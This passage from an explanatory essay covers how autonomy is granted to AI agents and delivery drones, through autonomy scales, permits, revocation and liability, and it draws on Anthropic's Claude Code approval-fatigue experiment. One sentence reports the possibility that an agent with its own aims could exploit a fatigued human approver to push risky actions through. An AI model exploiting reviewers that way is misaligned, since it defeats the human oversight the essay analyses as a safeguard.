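| L4 | Shared | People and machines solving problems together across a network |

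These levels rank kinds of intelligence, not reliability or lawfulness. A shield that stops a drone at a boundary is L0 and may be the most dependable part of the aircraft. A successful swindler breaks the law but is very good at the reasoning that defines L3. L4 describes a network, so it isn't clear which machine or company would hold the permission.

VERSES says that AIRS also ranks autonomy and matches systems with ways of governing them. The five levels don't specify an error rate or limit what a system may do alone. Granting more freedom at each level would be a mistake, since a system that plans further ahead can do more damage when its aims or its facts are wrong. The standards were meant to address that risk too, and VERSES (2023) told investors that they could help people steer AI systems even beyond human-level intelligence.

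Other scales describe what the human has to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank for remote-controlled undersea work. The best known is SAE J3016, SAE International's scale for automated driving, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within stated conditions, such as one district in dry weather, and a level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

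Robotics and Automation News (2025) credits these levels with setting clear expectations for driver responsibility. They do that well, but they don't indicate crash rates, so a level 4 taxi may be more or less safe than a level 2 family car.

Feng and his co-authors apply the same idea to AI agents. The examples in this table adapt their levels to the courier's drone:

| Level | User's role | What happens on a delivery |
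|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The dispatcher plans the route, and the drone helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together, and she can take the controls at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The drone plans and flies, and asks for her advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The drone asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

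Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. Designers can require a very capable drone to ask before each flight, or let a simple one operate alone if its task is narrow enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues' approach is more useful for a policy of gradual extension because it lets people limit autonomy even as capability increases.

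*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from permission to take part in an action. Its scale begins with systems that may only observe (A0) or recommend (A1). An A2 system needs approval before any action with consequences, and an A3 system can act alone within set limits. An A4 system may also delegate some of its authority to other machines. A courier's drone at that level could hire a ground robot to finish a delivery, and someone would have to check the robot's record as well as the drone's.

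In a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people judged a system's impact consistently but struggled to assign its level of autonomy under every framework tested. They did better when the levels had descriptive names such as "perception", "decision" and "action" than when they were called "low", "medium" and "high". A drone's permit should therefore describe in words what the drone may do without further approval.

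### How much autonomy people give

Programmers have been giving AI agents more autonomy, mostly without formal rules for the agents to read. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, which found that new users let the program run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. According to ScoutOS's *The State of AI Agents in 2026*, the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Those users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

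Experienced users thus seem to stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead, which is roughly what VERSES hoped for. But some of the increase may arise because people who distrust the program are less likely to reach their 750th session.

*Trust* is people's willingness to rely on a system, while *trustworthiness* is how well the system behaves when they do. Trust can grow even if trustworthiness doesn't. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

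The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The planted commands were no safer later on, so the testers had become less vigilant without any new evidence about the program. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so ordinary users may do somewhat better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue. Feng and his co-authors raise the more sinister possibility that an agent with its own aims could exploit a bored approver to get risky actions through.

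The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. The case for giving the agent more freedom rested largely on the weakness of the human check, and less on the agent's good record. A hospital could reach the same conclusion about an employee who approves 200 drone flights a day.

Users did push back on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. A courier would probably get better supervision by asking its dispatcher to approve each morning's routes than by asking her about every turn.

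### Permission for a place and a task

Sayegh expected governance to vary with a system's intelligence, its autonomy and people's trust in it. A permit can be more specific, for example by allowing one model of drone, running one version of its software, to carry samples autonomously along the railway by day. The same drone might need a dispatcher's approval for each flight over back gardens, and might not be allowed to fly near the school. Each of these conditions could be written as a precondition of the activity in the Spatial Web standard, with a credential to show that the drone meets it.

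Under this arrangement, a good record along the railway would widen permission only along the railway. This is cautious, but it leaves less evidence for each combination of place and task. If the courier's 3,000 clean flights fall evenly into ten combinations, each has only 300, and the bound for each is 1% instead of 0.1%. A regulator can pool the evidence where it has a reason to think the combinations are alike, such as two stretches of the same railway, but no credential contains that judgement about drones and railways.

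Permits also have to work across borders. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working on the equivalent problem in finance. Its *Project Tamga* explores how supervisors could verify licences that people can often check only within one country or institution. Similar verification would show a Belgian city that a drone's Dutch permit is genuine, but the city would still have to decide whether the Dutch tests were strict enough.

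### Taking permission back

An authority can revoke a drone's credential in seconds, but the revocation has no effect until the drone checks for it. A drone that checks once a minute while flying at 10 metres per second can travel up to 600 metres after its permission is revoked, and could go much further if it is out of radio contact. Permits that expire every few minutes unless the authority renews them would limit that distance, but a fault in the authority's server would then ground every drone in the city.

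The drone also can't simply stop when its permission is withdrawn. The emergency off-switch at level 5 of the scale by Feng and colleagues suits software on a computer, but switching off a drone above a school would make it fall. The drone has to fly to a safe landing place, which relies on the same system that has just lost permission. A separate, simpler controller would be better for that last flight.

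Claude Code already withdraws autonomy automatically. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval if it can't make progress. The user knows what the task is for, but reviewers of this kind missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Depending on the courier can make its permission harder to withdraw than any technical problem would. If the hospital has sold its vans and dismissed its drivers, revoking the courier's permit will leave patients without test results, so the hospital will be tempted to overlook violations that would have ended a trial. Keeping a few vans would be expensive, but without them the hospital may be unable to use its right to withdraw permission.

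### Who pays when the encoding is wrong

Suppose a road authority publishes an encoding that omits *r3*, the rule against crossing into oncoming traffic. A car that obeys every rule in the encoding crosses the line to make way for an ambulance and hits a lorry, putting the lorry driver in hospital.

Blaming an autonomous car won't help the person it acts for. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it told a customer. *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) treats delegated agency and moral agency as separate concepts. A car, for example, can act on someone's behalf without being able to bear blame.

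*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper by Natasha Blycha and colleagues, argues that unpredictability is no excuse. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and give less weight to exactly how it happened. A manufacturer that knows encodings sometimes contain mistakes would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a particular one. How much protection developers owe the public is now at issue in a California court, where the state sued OpenAI on 16 November over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents.

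Whether the official encoding is mandatory could decide who pays. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove negligence. But a manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from complying with legal requirements. If the law obliged the manufacturer to use the encoding, the lorry driver might have to pursue the road authority instead. The defence would probably fail if the encoding was only recommended, so manufacturers would have a good reason to lobby for mandatory encodings.

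Governments can also harm people with their own encodings. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software often divided a year's income by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they had no income and properly claimed benefits. The scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

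Dividing by 26 is a very easy rule to read, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The scheme still went ahead and ran for years. A notation can't ensure that someone has the power and the will to act on an audit, and an audit needs such a person.

Blycha and her co-authors are mainly concerned with identifying who is responsible for an AI agent. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They call this the *legal attribution gap*. Their proposed remedy, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register AI systems and data as legal objects, each linked to at least one identified person or organisation. Digital contracts and other digital legal instruments would govern these objects, and software would evaluate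 the instruments when an agent acts. A clause in each instrument could incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

Like the Spatial Web standard, AULA checks an action against the applicable rules, but it places more emphasis on who is accountable for the result. After the collision with the lorry, investigators could look up who was accountable for the car. They would still have to discover that *r3* was missing, because a registry can identify a faulty rule's owner without revealing the fault. An unregistered drone over the hospital would also remain as hard to trace as it is now. The paper lists drafting and participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and empirical validation among its open questions.

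The paper also warns that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) would discourage the use of AI agents unless companies had infrastructure for managing and insuring the risk. Judging by motor insurance, that infrastructure can be fairly simple. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car generally has to compensate the victim first and can then claim against whoever caused the accident. Under a similar scheme, the lorry driver would be compensated without having to wait for experts to settle their argument about *r3*.

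Insurance also protects victims if the company that wrote the encoding runs out of money. When VERSES ended its AI operations in June 2026, it said it had already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" in February and had failed to arrange a merger or sell its assets. By the end of that month, its chief financial officer and interim chief executive had both resigned, according to VERSES (2026). A permit for an autonomous system could require insurance that continues after the supplier goes out of business, for as long as cars still use the supplier's rules.
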